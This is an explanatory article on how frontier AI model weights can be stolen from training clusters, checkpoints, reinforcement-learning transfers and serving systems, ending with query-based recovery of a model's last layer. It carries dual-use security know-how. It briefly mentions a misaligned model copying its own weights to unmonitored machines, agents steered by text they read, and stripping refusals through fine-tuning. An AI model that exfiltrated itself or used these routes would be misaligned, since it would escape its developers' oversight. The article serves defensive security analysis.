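# How the weights of frontier AI models can be stolen during training and during inference, and what side-channel attacks reveal

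## What are model weights, and what does a thief gain by copying them?

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly short description of how to combine them with an input. A computer sets the weights during training, through a long run of small adjustments based on huge amounts of text and other data. When training ends, the weights stop changing and the developer runs the model to answer users, which is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the file can also run the model, without the developer. Most of the worry about such copying concerns frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

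A thief can try to steal the weights during training or inference. The direct way is to break in and copy the file. Some indirect methods use side channels, which are unintended signals of a computation, such as a chip's power use, its radio emissions or the time the computation takes. An observer can infer secret data from these signals.

### What the numbers do and how training sets them

The basic operation is multiplication followed by addition. One unit of a neural network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds up the products and one further learned number, the bias:

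y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A simple fixed function then changes the result, for example by replacing negative values with zero, before it goes on to the next units. A layer consists of thousands of such units working on the same inputs, so its weights form a matrix W and the whole layer computes Wx + b. A large language model stacks many layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into lists of numbers, and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. Security writers usually count the biases among the weights, as the American research organisation RAND does in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

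Training starts from random weights and repeats one cycle an enormous number of times. The model processes a batch of text and gives its probabilities for each next token. A loss function turns the errors into a single number L. For language models L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a confident miss costs a lot. An algorithm named backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and computes, for each weight separately, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight takes a small step the other way:

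w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a toy model with one weight, w = 0.5, should turn the input 2 into the output 3 but gives 1. With the squared error (wx − 3)² as the loss, the derivative is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, and with η = 0.05 the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.9. The output is now 1.8, which is closer to 3. A frontier model updates all its weights at once in the same way.

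The training software also stores optimiser state, which consists of extra numbers for each weight that help determine the next training step. The finished model can run without them. The software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state at one moment.

### How large a copy is, and why the chip needs it in the clear

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) if each weight is stored in two bytes, a common precision. Engineers often round weights to fewer bits to save memory, which usually reduces quality somewhat. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model takes up 0.5 TB. Either version fits on a portable drive that anyone can buy. Running the model takes more hardware. With chips that hold 100 gigabytes of memory each, the larger version needs at least twenty chips and the smaller one at least five, not counting working memory.

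RAND expects the large size of the weights to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists size first among the defender's advantages. The attacker's advantage, according to the same paper, is that users expect to make an extremely large number of calls to the weights every day. A model in service therefore sends out a great deal of data even when no one is stealing it.

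An operator can encrypt the weights on disk and while they cross a network, but they have to be decrypted before the chip can use them, because ordinary multiplication with encrypted weights gives nonsense. (Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a model of this size.) The plain weights therefore exist somewhere inside the chip, and the hardware fetches them from memory repeatedly as it produces tokens. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate and encrypt data in use, reduces the number of places where the weights appear unencrypted but does not eliminate them.

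### What the thief gets, and what is still missing

The obvious gain is avoiding the cost of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated inference cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would pay for roughly 16 trillion tokens of output. Both models are long out of date, and training now costs more. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and engineering.

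For public safety, the loss of control matters more than the loss of money. A provider can monitor what customers ask through its interface, refuse some requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. The thief can also remove the refusals trained into the model with a short course of further training, known as fine-tuning, because those refusals sit in the weights. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the RAND report's lead author, makes both points. *AI Security Priorities* adds that the thief could then distribute the version without guardrails at scale.

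A thief can also use the copied weights to search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. To guide the search, the thief computes derivatives with respect to the input, much as training computes them with respect to the weights. The search runs offline, so the company can't log the failed attempts. A prompt that works on the copy has a good chance of working on the original, as long as the company still serves the same weights and no separate filter catches the prompt.

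The commercial value of a stolen model is less clear. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), claims that a competitor could serve one "at negligible marginal cost". Banerjee doubts this in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post which its author warns was hastily written. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI, and that the original developer could expose a public copy by training the model to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase. Banerjee's argument is the stronger one for open resale, since the thief saves on training but still pays for chips and power. The objection does not apply to private use by a state or a criminal group. Banerjee guesses that a sale to another state might bring $100 million or more, but perhaps much less if freely downloadable models trail the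 frontier by only a couple of months.

According to Banerjee, the most valuable thing to steal may be an unreleased model, if it speeds up AI research. A competitor that has fallen behind could use the model for its own research and catch up. Banerjee's list of possible thieves also includes people who don't seek profit, such as activists who would publish the weights on principle, and a misaligned model that could copy its own weights to unmonitored machines.

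The thief still needs a few things that the file does not supply. They need chips for inference. They also need the architecture, meaning the number and shape of the layers and how they connect. RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights, but Nevo cautions that this does not always work completely. Finally, they need software to serve the model and people who understand machine learning, though Nevo calls these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. The thief is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, which Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* defines as one whose weights are public while the methods that generated them are not. Many people run such models without learning those methods, although they get documentation that a thief may lack.

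Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, asked Nevo whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one worthless. He granted that obsolescence matters for competition between countries, though a theft might still save the thief years. He thought it hardly matters for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out.

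RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

### Why weights, when know-how may be worth as much

RAND gives two reasons for focusing on weights over an AI company's other assets. The first, described above, is that weights concentrate the value of compute, data and algorithmic improvements in one file, and anyone who wants to reproduce them by other means needs all three. The second is that weights are easier to defend than the other assets. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public sources or commercial brokers. Weights are bulky, and most people who work with them never need to read them out in full, so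 a company can put them behind an interface that answers queries and makes copying difficult.

Some writers consider the know-how for building a model more valuable than its weights. *Lock Down the Labs*, a *Situational Awareness* essay written when GPT-4 was the obvious model to steal, calls algorithmic secrets "arguably even more important right now". It argues that if better methods let a developer reach the same result with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, stealing those methods is in effect stealing a cluster ten or a hundred times larger. The essay also argues that the GPT-4 weights would do China little good without the methods behind them, but predicts that weights will become critical once models can automate AI research.

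RAND has since moved part of the way towards this view. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. They say that a thief can deploy stolen weights immediately but can apply a stolen insight to one model generation after another, so certain insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model. But a training recipe is only useful to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, or to someone who can sell it to them. A well-funded rival laboratory may therefore want the recipe more, while a group that could never train a frontier model gains far more from the weights.

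### RAND's threat model and how far to trust its scores

Much of the later discussion uses terms from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the scale of a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the full definitions, which the table summarizes.

| Class | Rough upper scale of one operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|
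| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with less money and far more access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
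| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the classes OC1 to OC5. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart an OC3 operation. The definition of SL5 is more tentative, saying only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

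The report then lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten second copy of the weights. The other five are AI-specific attacks, nontrivial access to data or networks (including side channels), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The report includes a vector if there is evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Most vectors are steps in a longer operation and would not give an attacker the weights on their own.

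RAND scores the feasibility of each vector for each class of attacker from 1 to 5, based on how likely a single operation is to succeed using that vector against an average technology company with only basic security. The scores are based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion) from national security, the security industry and AI companies, showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND calls the results a rough average, by which it means a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

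A score of 4 therefore summarizes what experts believed in 2024 and isn't based on a count of attempts and successes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but they disagreed about the strongest states, and their answers on side-channel attacks varied especially widely. RAND thinks that if the estimates are wrong overall, they probably understate the threat, because most operations by highly resourced states never become public.

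### Four things that go by the name of model theft

Most of the attack vectors lead to the simplest kind of theft, copying the weights file. The thief gets every weight exactly as the developer has it, so the copy behaves identically to the original.

To reconstruct weights from side channels, an attacker records power use, radio emissions, timing or memory traffic while a chip computes with the weights, then infers their values from the recordings without opening the weight file. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of frontier weights this way, because there is so much data and the channels are so slow. It sees more practical danger in a side channel that leaks something small, such as the key that decrypts the weight file.

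Query-based extraction requires only the access a customer has. Every answer carries some information about the weights that produced it, so an attacker can choose inputs carefully and try to compute parameters from the outputs. RAND's experts disagreed about how plausible this is, with ratings from very easy to obviously infeasible.

In distillation, an attacker collects a model's outputs and trains another model on them, without copying the original weights. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* describes this as a shortcut to a similar model. The new model has its own weights and may have a different architecture, and it copies the original's behaviour only as far as the training succeeds. In its discussion of distillation, RAND cites a study of "model extraction attacks" that replicate what a model does, so a report of "extraction" may not involve any recovered weights.

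## How can weights be stolen while a model is being trained?

During training, a model's current weights are split across thousands of chips, and the network carries pieces between machines for every batch. The training software regularly saves complete copies so that a crash doesn't ruin the run. Later in training, it also sends complete copies to other machines, which generate answers for the model to learn from. RAND lists model training and the research environment as two of the five settings in which a developer has to protect weights. The other three are the company's internal use of the model, the public interface, and installations run by another organisation.

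### Pieces spread over a cluster

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes recent training runs in unusual detail. Poolside, which develops coding models, trained the larger model, M.1, on 6,144 Nvidia H200 GPUs; it has 225.8 billion weights. M.1 isn't a frontier model, but frontier companies rarely publish as much about their clusters.

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang et al., 2026), a paper on saving the state of a training run, describes the usual ways of dividing the work. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of machines a few consecutive layers. Tensor parallelism cuts a single weight matrix into parts and puts them on different GPUs. Data parallelism runs several copies of the model, each on a different part of the batch. These copies would otherwise store the same numbers, so a method called ZeRO divides the optimiser state among them and, in its most thorough version,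 the weights as well.

If the software divided a model of one trillion weights evenly among 6,144 GPUs, each would store about 0.3 gigabytes of weights, so a thief who read one GPU's memory at one moment would get almost nothing. A thief who read it throughout a batch might get much more. A GPU needs the complete matrix to compute a layer, so under full ZeRO the GPUs first exchange their pieces in an operation called all-gather. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each of N devices receives (N − 1)/N of the total. If eight GPUs share 16 gigabytes of weights, each starts with 2 and receives the other 14. Each GPU discards the pieces it received after the calculation, and the exchange repeats for the next layer. If the developer uses no other kind of division, every GPU handles every weight during each batch. Pipeline parallelism limits each GPU to certain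 layers, and tensor parallelism limits it to a slice of each layer.

The training software can read these pieces, and so can any other program with enough privileges on the same machines. Every machine runs the same software, so one compromised component can reach all of them. Poolside's training code, like much of the field's, builds on the PyTorch library. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious package into pre-release versions of PyTorch, and it extracted sensitive data from the systems that installed it. RAND cites this case along with flaws in Ray, a framework many leading AI companies use. Those flaws let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing time to mine cryptocurrency.

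Attackers can also get in through the system that assigns jobs to machines, because anyone who controls it can start their own jobs. Poolside runs its jobs on Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing clusters. RAND notes that hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left their Kubernetes administration consoles open to the internet without a password.

Hardware failures add a physical route to the weights. Han and colleagues cite Meta's figures for a 54-day stretch of training Llama 3, when 419 unexpected failures interrupted the job, nearly eight a day, and GPUs caused 59 percent of them. Technicians have to replace the broken parts, and RAND counts maintenance staff among the people whose access an attacker can exploit. A discarded GPU is of little use to a thief because its memory loses its contents without power, but disks keep their data, and RAND knows of several companies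 that disposed of drives without properly destroying the data on them.

A thief could also tap the network to capture weights in transit, which RAND includes in its wiretap vector. Inside a data centre, this would mean tapping many cables and working out which piece belongs where. A run that spans several data centres also uses cables outside the guarded buildings. Distant sites can't exchange data as fast as machines in one hall, so one approach is to let each site train its own copy for many steps and send the others only the accumulated change, known as a pseudo-gradient. Every site then holds a complete copy of the model, which gives a thief more places to try. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the amount of data the sites exchange. Someone who taps an unencrypted link between the sites gets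 only the changes, but if they already have a full copy from an earlier date, they could use the changes to keep it current.

### What a checkpoint contains

With several failures a day, a training run would never finish without saved progress, so the software saves checkpoints. A checkpoint has to restore the training state exactly, so it contains much more data than the weights alone.

In mixed-precision training, the usual method, GPUs calculate with 16-bit weights because this is fast. But 16 bits are too coarse to record the tiny change each batch makes to a weight. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a weight of 1 that should grow by 0.0001 with each batch would be rounded back to 1 every time. The software therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, adds each change to that copy, and rounds the result to 16 bits for the next batch.

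Most developers also use a more elaborate update rule than plain subtraction of the derivative. The best known is Adam, which stores two running averages for each weight, one of the derivative g and one of its square:

m(new) = β₁ · m(old) + (1 − β₁) · g

v(new) = β₂ · v(old) + (1 − β₂) · g²

w(new) = w(old) − η · m(new) / (√v(new) + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1 and determine how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first average smooths out differences between batches. Dividing by the square root of the second prevents oversized updates to weights with large derivatives. The full rule also corrects the averages during the first steps.

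For a model of one trillion weights, the sizes add up as follows.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Total size | Necessary for running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | Yes |
| Master copy, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB | No |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 8 TB | No |
| Whole checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB | Only the first 2 TB |

*LLMTailor* (2026) also reports that a checkpoint takes up at least seven times as much space as the 16-bit model. *Placement Semantics* counts 16 bytes per weight in GPU memory, because the GPU also holds a 2-byte derivative for each weight. A checkpoint can leave out the derivatives, since the next batch produces new ones.

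A checkpoint of 14 TB is common, but some training methods produce smaller ones. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a version of Adam that stores its two averages in 4 or 2 bytes per weight instead of 8, which would reduce the checkpoint to 10 or 8 TB. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting checkpoints by more than half with no measurable loss of quality. Its tests included fine-tuning a model of 8 billion weights, which is far from frontier scale. Poolside uses an update rule called Muon, which needs one running average for most weights instead of Adam's two.

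A thief who just wants to run the model needs only the working weights, which take up 2 TB of the 14 TB checkpoint. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the whole checkpoint would take about three hours to copy, and the working weights would take 27 minutes. If the thief can first round the weights to four bits on the victim's machines, they shrink to 0.5 TB and take less than seven minutes to copy. However, the developer may cap outgoing traffic well below that speed.

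The 2 TB are spread across many files because each GPU saves its own part of the checkpoint. The thief needs all the files that hold weights, plus a description of how they fit together. This slows down someone who grabs files at random, but an intruder who can run the company's training code can use it to assemble them.

### Where checkpoints pile up

Developers may save the training state in several places so that they can restart quickly after a small failure and still recover from a large one. Han and colleagues propose using the ordinary memory of the same machine, the memory of a neighbouring machine in the same rack, and remote storage. Small, frequent records of recent changes stay in memory, and complete checkpoints go to remote storage less often. They tested this design on 16 GPUs with models of up to 40 billion weights, so their results don't show what frontier companies do. However,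 their review of other systems shows that remote storage is the normal last resort, because it survives when a whole rack loses power.

Remote storage is also where ordinary mistakes and stolen credentials matter most. Disk encryption protects the data if someone steals the disks, but not if someone takes over an account with permission to read the files, and the training job needs such an account to restart. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token granted more access than they intended. That much space could hold two full checkpoints of the trillion-weight model, or 19 copies of its working weights.

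Staff also load checkpoints onto other machines inside the company to test how the run is going, compare versions, or start experiments. Poolside's records connect every checkpoint, evaluation and deployment to the training run that produced it, which makes it possible to find the copies later. RAND describes "additional (less secure) copies" as an attack vector, and its examples are easy to lose track of: checkpoints left over from training and a copy that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. A thief who finds such a copy can avoid the well-guarded storage, and the security team may not know the copy existed.

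In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 protection possible, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to confine them to data centres. She estimated, without public data, that most frontier companies were at around SL2 and moving towards SL3. RAND's benchmark for SL2 already bars weights from laptops, but it allows several untracked copies on the company's servers if each meets the security rules.

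### Fresh copies for reinforcement learning

Late in training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a set of tasks, a program or another model scores the answers, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is ordinary inference, so many systems do it on separate machines with separate software. *WeightBridge* (2026), a paper on moving weights between the training and inference machines, explains why the software differs. Training handles large batches, while text generation needs code that responds quickly to small amounts of work. The two programs also arrange the weights differently in memory, so the weights have to be converted during each transfer.

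Whenever the training machines change the weights, the machines that generate answers need the new version. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, every process that generates answers has its own copy of the weights and updates it after each training step. The developers made this up to four times faster by replacing the weights mid-answer without pausing. In a larger system, twenty groups of machines might each hold a complete copy of the trillion-weight model. One update would then move 40 TB, and a thousand updates would move 40,000 TB.

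How the weights travel from the training GPUs to the machines that generate answers affects how they can be stolen. *Laminar* (2025) describes earlier systems that passed the weights through a shared file system or a database. Any account with the right permissions can read files on a shared system, so a single stolen password may be enough. *Laminar* rejects this route because it is too slow for large models, and instead keeps the latest weights in the ordinary memory of the machines that generate answers, where the operating system and programs with administrator rights can read them. *LlamaRL* (2025) sends each training GPU's piece of the weights directly to the GPUs that generate answers, with no central server in between. That leaves fewer intermediate copies, so an intruder has to get onto the machines or the network that connects them.

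For a thief who only wants to run the model, the machines that generate the model's answers are a better target than the training machines. Each group of them holds the full set of 16-bit weights, without the optimiser state, already arranged for a standard inference program. These machines may also carry out the actions the model writes. Poolside, for example, trains its models for agentic coding, in which the model calls tools and runs code over many steps. RAND lists code execution triggered by prompts among its AI-specific attack vectors, and warns that a model's unchecked output can exploit flaws in other software. If the program that runs the model's code isn't well isolated from the one that holds the weights, a flaw in the first can expose the weights.

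Recent work has made the transfers much smaller. A single training step often changes a weight too little to alter its 16-bit value, which is also why the master copy is needed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* uses this to send only the weights whose 16-bit value has changed, so the receiving machine ends up with exactly the same numbers as after a full transfer. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports transfers 32 to 54 times smaller, and up to about 100 times smaller after further compression.

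Smaller updates are meant to speed up training, but they could also help a defender detect theft. Shrinking updates by a factor of 100 reduces an update for one copy of the trillion-weight model from 2 TB to 20 GB. If the network carries 2 TB to each group after every step, a thief's 2 TB transfer looks like one more update. If updates are only 20 GB, that transfer is a hundred times larger than normal. This helps only if someone is monitoring the internal network, and a thief could still copy the weights slowly to avoid notice.

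### What an unfinished model is worth

The value of an unfinished checkpoint depends mostly on when the thief copies it. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict general text, uses nearly all the data. Poolside trained both models on more than 30 trillion tokens at this stage. It then used about 60 billion tokens of instruction data and made three passes over roughly 40 billion more, mostly examples of agentic coding. These later stages add up to 180 billion tokens, or about 0.6 percent of the pre-training total. (Reinforcement learning came last and doesn't fit the comparison, because the model generates its own text to learn from.)

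An early checkpoint is worth little to a thief, who could download a better model for free. The loss falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, so the model soon writes fluent text but still lacks most of the knowledge and skill that would make it worth stealing.

Later in the run, a stolen checkpoint's value depends on the learning rate. Poolside trained XS.2, its smaller model, by raising the rate to a peak, holding it there, and lowering it over the last 30 percent of the steps. While the rate is high, each step is so large that the weights keep overshooting good values, and the model performs worse than it could once the rate is lowered and the weights settle. Poolside points out that a developer can take one checkpoint from the stable phase, when the rate is held at its peak, and finish it several times with different mixtures of data, each time in a shorter run. A thief with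 a cluster and suitable data could do the same, so a checkpoint from this phase is worth more to them than one would expect from its test scores.

Such a thief has some use for the other 12 TB. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimiser state essential for restarting training, and *LLMTailor* warns that leaving it out can cause large spikes or noisy updates. Both papers are about developers who want to resume training without disruption, but a thief can accept some disruption. People regularly fine-tune open-weight models released without optimiser state by starting the averages from zero and raising the learning rate gradually. A thief who left the state behind would probably need to do some extra training, but the weights would still be usable.

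Checkpoints from late in pre-training are nearly as good as one another. Poolside made the final base version of XS.2 by averaging its ten most recent checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones, to reduce the variation between them. Stealing any of the ten would have given a thief something close to the finished base model. A thief's head start over the public can be short, though. Poolside released XS.2 five weeks after training began, and then published the weights.

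A thief who can choose will usually want the latest checkpoint rather than a base model, even though the base model has not yet been taught to refuse anything. Refusals are easy to remove from a finished model, as Thiergart also says, so safety training hardly lowers a stolen model's value to someone planning misuse. The other parts of post-training add a lot of value. A base model continues a text when a user wants an answer, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and keep working on a long task. Instruction data is fairly easy to find or generate, but a good reinforcement learning setup is harder to reproduce because it needs many tasks with reliable scoring and a large amount of inference.

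### Why so many people need access

Researchers improve a model by running experiments on it, and most experiments start from an existing checkpoint. Poolside has made this easy by keeping all experiments as code in a single repository, sharing the tools across the whole company, and letting any researcher copy and adapt an earlier training run. Someone from outside the core post-training team ran the first post-training stages of XS.2 without having to coordinate with anyone. Poolside credits this way of working for the five-week schedule.

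The same openness helps an intruder, because an attacker who steals one researcher's credentials also gets that researcher's access. RAND notes that measures limiting what insiders can do also limit outsiders who pose as insiders. Its experts largely agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people who have access to roughly the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks that copy-resistant interfaces can ease the conflict.

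A company can't rely on loyalty alone, because a recruiter doesn't have to reveal who they work for. RAND describes how an intelligence service can adapt its story to the employee. The recruiter can tell someone who thinks AI companies should be more open that the theft will bring transparency, or tell someone who thinks AI progress is too fast that the theft will slow it down. Employees who would never knowingly help a foreign state may agree to steal weights for one of these reasons.

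AI agents now do some of the research work. Poolside uses them to design experiments, run them and fix problems, and gives them a single entry point to the full history of its research, including the associated assets and artifacts. Poolside doesn't say whether the agents can read checkpoints or only see that they exist. An agent with a researcher's permissions poses the same problem as a researcher, and an outsider might also steer it through text it reads. Thiergart argues that companies should treat such systems as a new kind of insider threat.

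Governments usually deal with insiders by compartmentalising, so that each person knows only what their own work requires. Thiergart thinks that the strict version typical of American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She adds that few frontier engineers would agree to move to the remote places where data centres are, so they will keep working over a network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless make compartmentalisation their main principle for protecting research methods, and accept that the stricter levels would change how a company operates. They take no position on whether the protection justifies that change, which they think depends on the method and the adversary.

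### What else an intruder finds there

Training data is the largest thing a thief could take. At about four bytes per token, Poolside's 30 trillion tokens come to more than 100 TB, many times the size of the model. Poolside's final data mixture is a table of eight percentages, and the way the company chose them may be more useful to a thief than the data itself. For each study of the mixture, Poolside trained about 60 small models on different combinations, then used the results to predict which combination would work best. In a small-scale test, the chosen mixture raised scores on one coding benchmark by 43 percent and on a set of school mathematics problems by 41 percent, but slightly lowered scores on common-sense questions.

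Poolside's rule for setting the peak learning rate is even shorter. With N as the number of weights active for each token and D as the number of training tokens, it reads:

peak learning rate = 10^4.488 · N^(−0.4639) · D^(−0.2661)

Poolside found the three constants by training models of four sizes with six learning rates and five amounts of data, for up to 120 combinations. It published the result, but at a company that keeps such rules secret, an intruder could photograph one on a screen without triggering any limit on outgoing data.

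According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, such methods are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of staff, so an intruder in the research environment is likely to come across some while looking for the weights. They add that the weights themselves can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Thiergart argues that an adversary who knows how a company trains its models is also better equipped to sabotage the next run.

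## How can weights be stolen from a model in service?

After training, the developer copies the final weights to the machines that answer users. Each copy is complete and ready to run, and the machines that hold it must stay open to requests from the internet. A thief can break into one of these machines and take the weights. A thief can also use the model as a paying customer and try to compute the weights from its answers, but this has recovered only one layer of a commercial language model.

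### The path from storage to the chip

Operators usually store the weights as encrypted files. When a serving machine starts up, it identifies itself to a key service, receives the key, reads the files and decrypts them in ordinary memory. It then copies each piece to the GPU that will use it, which keeps the unencrypted weights in its own memory for as long as the machine serves users. Many operators also leave a copy on the machine's local disk, because fetching terabytes over the network after every restart takes too long.

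Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced restrictions for GPT-6 Astra, including checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation. OpenAI considers the model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Checkpoint encryption protects the stored weight files but not the decrypted copy in a serving machine.

A 16-bit copy of the trillion-weight model needs three machines, each with eight 100-gigabyte chips. A four-bit copy fits on one machine, and anyone who controls that machine can copy all of it.

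A popular service runs many such groups of chips, called replicas, in parallel. With 200 replicas, the developer has 200 complete copies of the weights in working memory, spread over several regions to shorten delays and survive outages. Customers can sometimes see signs of these copies. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) found that OpenAI's interface answered identical requests with one of several slightly different sets of probabilities, perhaps because several instances of the model were running on different hardware.

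RAND points out that commercial use requires a model to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate it. Some copies also run outside the developer's own operations, because cloud companies host models for their customers and a few organisations want a model on their own premises. The security of these weights also depends on another organisation's administrators, technicians and security practices.

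*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards running smaller models on cameras, drones and vehicles. These devices block direct access to the weights, but the customer has physical possession of the device and can try physical side-channel attacks for as long as they like.

### What a break-in exposes

The program that serves a model processes text from strangers while it has the decrypted weights in memory. If an attacker can make this program run their code, that code gets the program's permissions and can read the weights without the encryption key. As in a training cluster, an attacker who gets into one machine of a replica has a good chance of getting into the rest.

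Security researchers disclosed several flaws of this kind in 2025. Some involved the messages that the parts of a serving system exchange. Most of this software uses Python, which has a format for sending data, called pickle, that can also carry instructions that run when the receiver opens the message. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several widely used serving programs, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, opened pickle messages from the network without checking where they came from. The flaw had spread because developers copied the same few lines of code from one project to another.

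An outsider can also combine small flaws to take full control of a server. In August 2025 the security company Wiz described a chain of flaws in Nvidia's Triton, another serving program. An attacker could start from an error message that revealed the name of an internal memory area and end up running code on the server without logging in. Servers for models that accept images, sound or video have more places for such flaws, because they have to decode files that anyone can send.

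A third group of flaws affects containers, in which operators usually run programs and which are meant to isolate each program from the rest of the machine. Wiz reported in July 2025 that a malicious container could use a flaw in Nvidia's software for giving containers access to GPUs to break out and gain administrator rights on the host. If several customers share the machine, that could expose all their models. These disclosures describe what an attacker could have done before the fixes, and none reports the theft of a frontier model's weights.

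Administrator rights on the host are normally enough to read the memory of every program on it, though confidential computing aims to change this. An attacker with an account that can manage the service may not need to break into a running machine. They can start another replica, and the system will fetch, decrypt and load the weights. Operators add and remove replicas as demand changes, so one more start may not attract attention. The account could also belong to an employee of a cloud partner.

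All of these routes give the thief the exact weights, but the thief still has to move half a terabyte to two terabytes out of the network unnoticed. A customer's requests never move the weights, which is one reason researchers have asked how much someone can learn from the answers alone.

### How answers reveal the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered part of a commercial language model's weights this way. Their method targets the last layer, which turns the model's internal result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The earlier layers reduce the prompt to a list of h numbers, the hidden vector, where h is the width of the model. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W with one row per token:

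z = W · g(prompt)

Here g(prompt) is the hidden vector and z contains the scores (logits). The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192, so the 32,000 scores in each answer depend on only a few thousand numbers.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows what follows from this.

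| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt B, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt C, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the attacker can see only the scores. In every row, the score for prompt C equals the score for A minus the score for B. The third prompt adds no information, and neither would a fourth, because the scores for any prompt are a weighted sum of the columns for A and B. The score vectors have four entries but lie in a two-dimensional plane, so the width is 2.

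With thousands of columns, nobody can spot such mixtures by eye, so the attacker computes the singular values of the score matrix, which measure how far the collected vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. For the three columns above, they are about 8.95, 3.99 and 0. Two are above zero, which again gives a width of 2. Real scores contain rounding errors that make the remaining values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the largest drop between consecutive values. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found that drop after 2,047 values.

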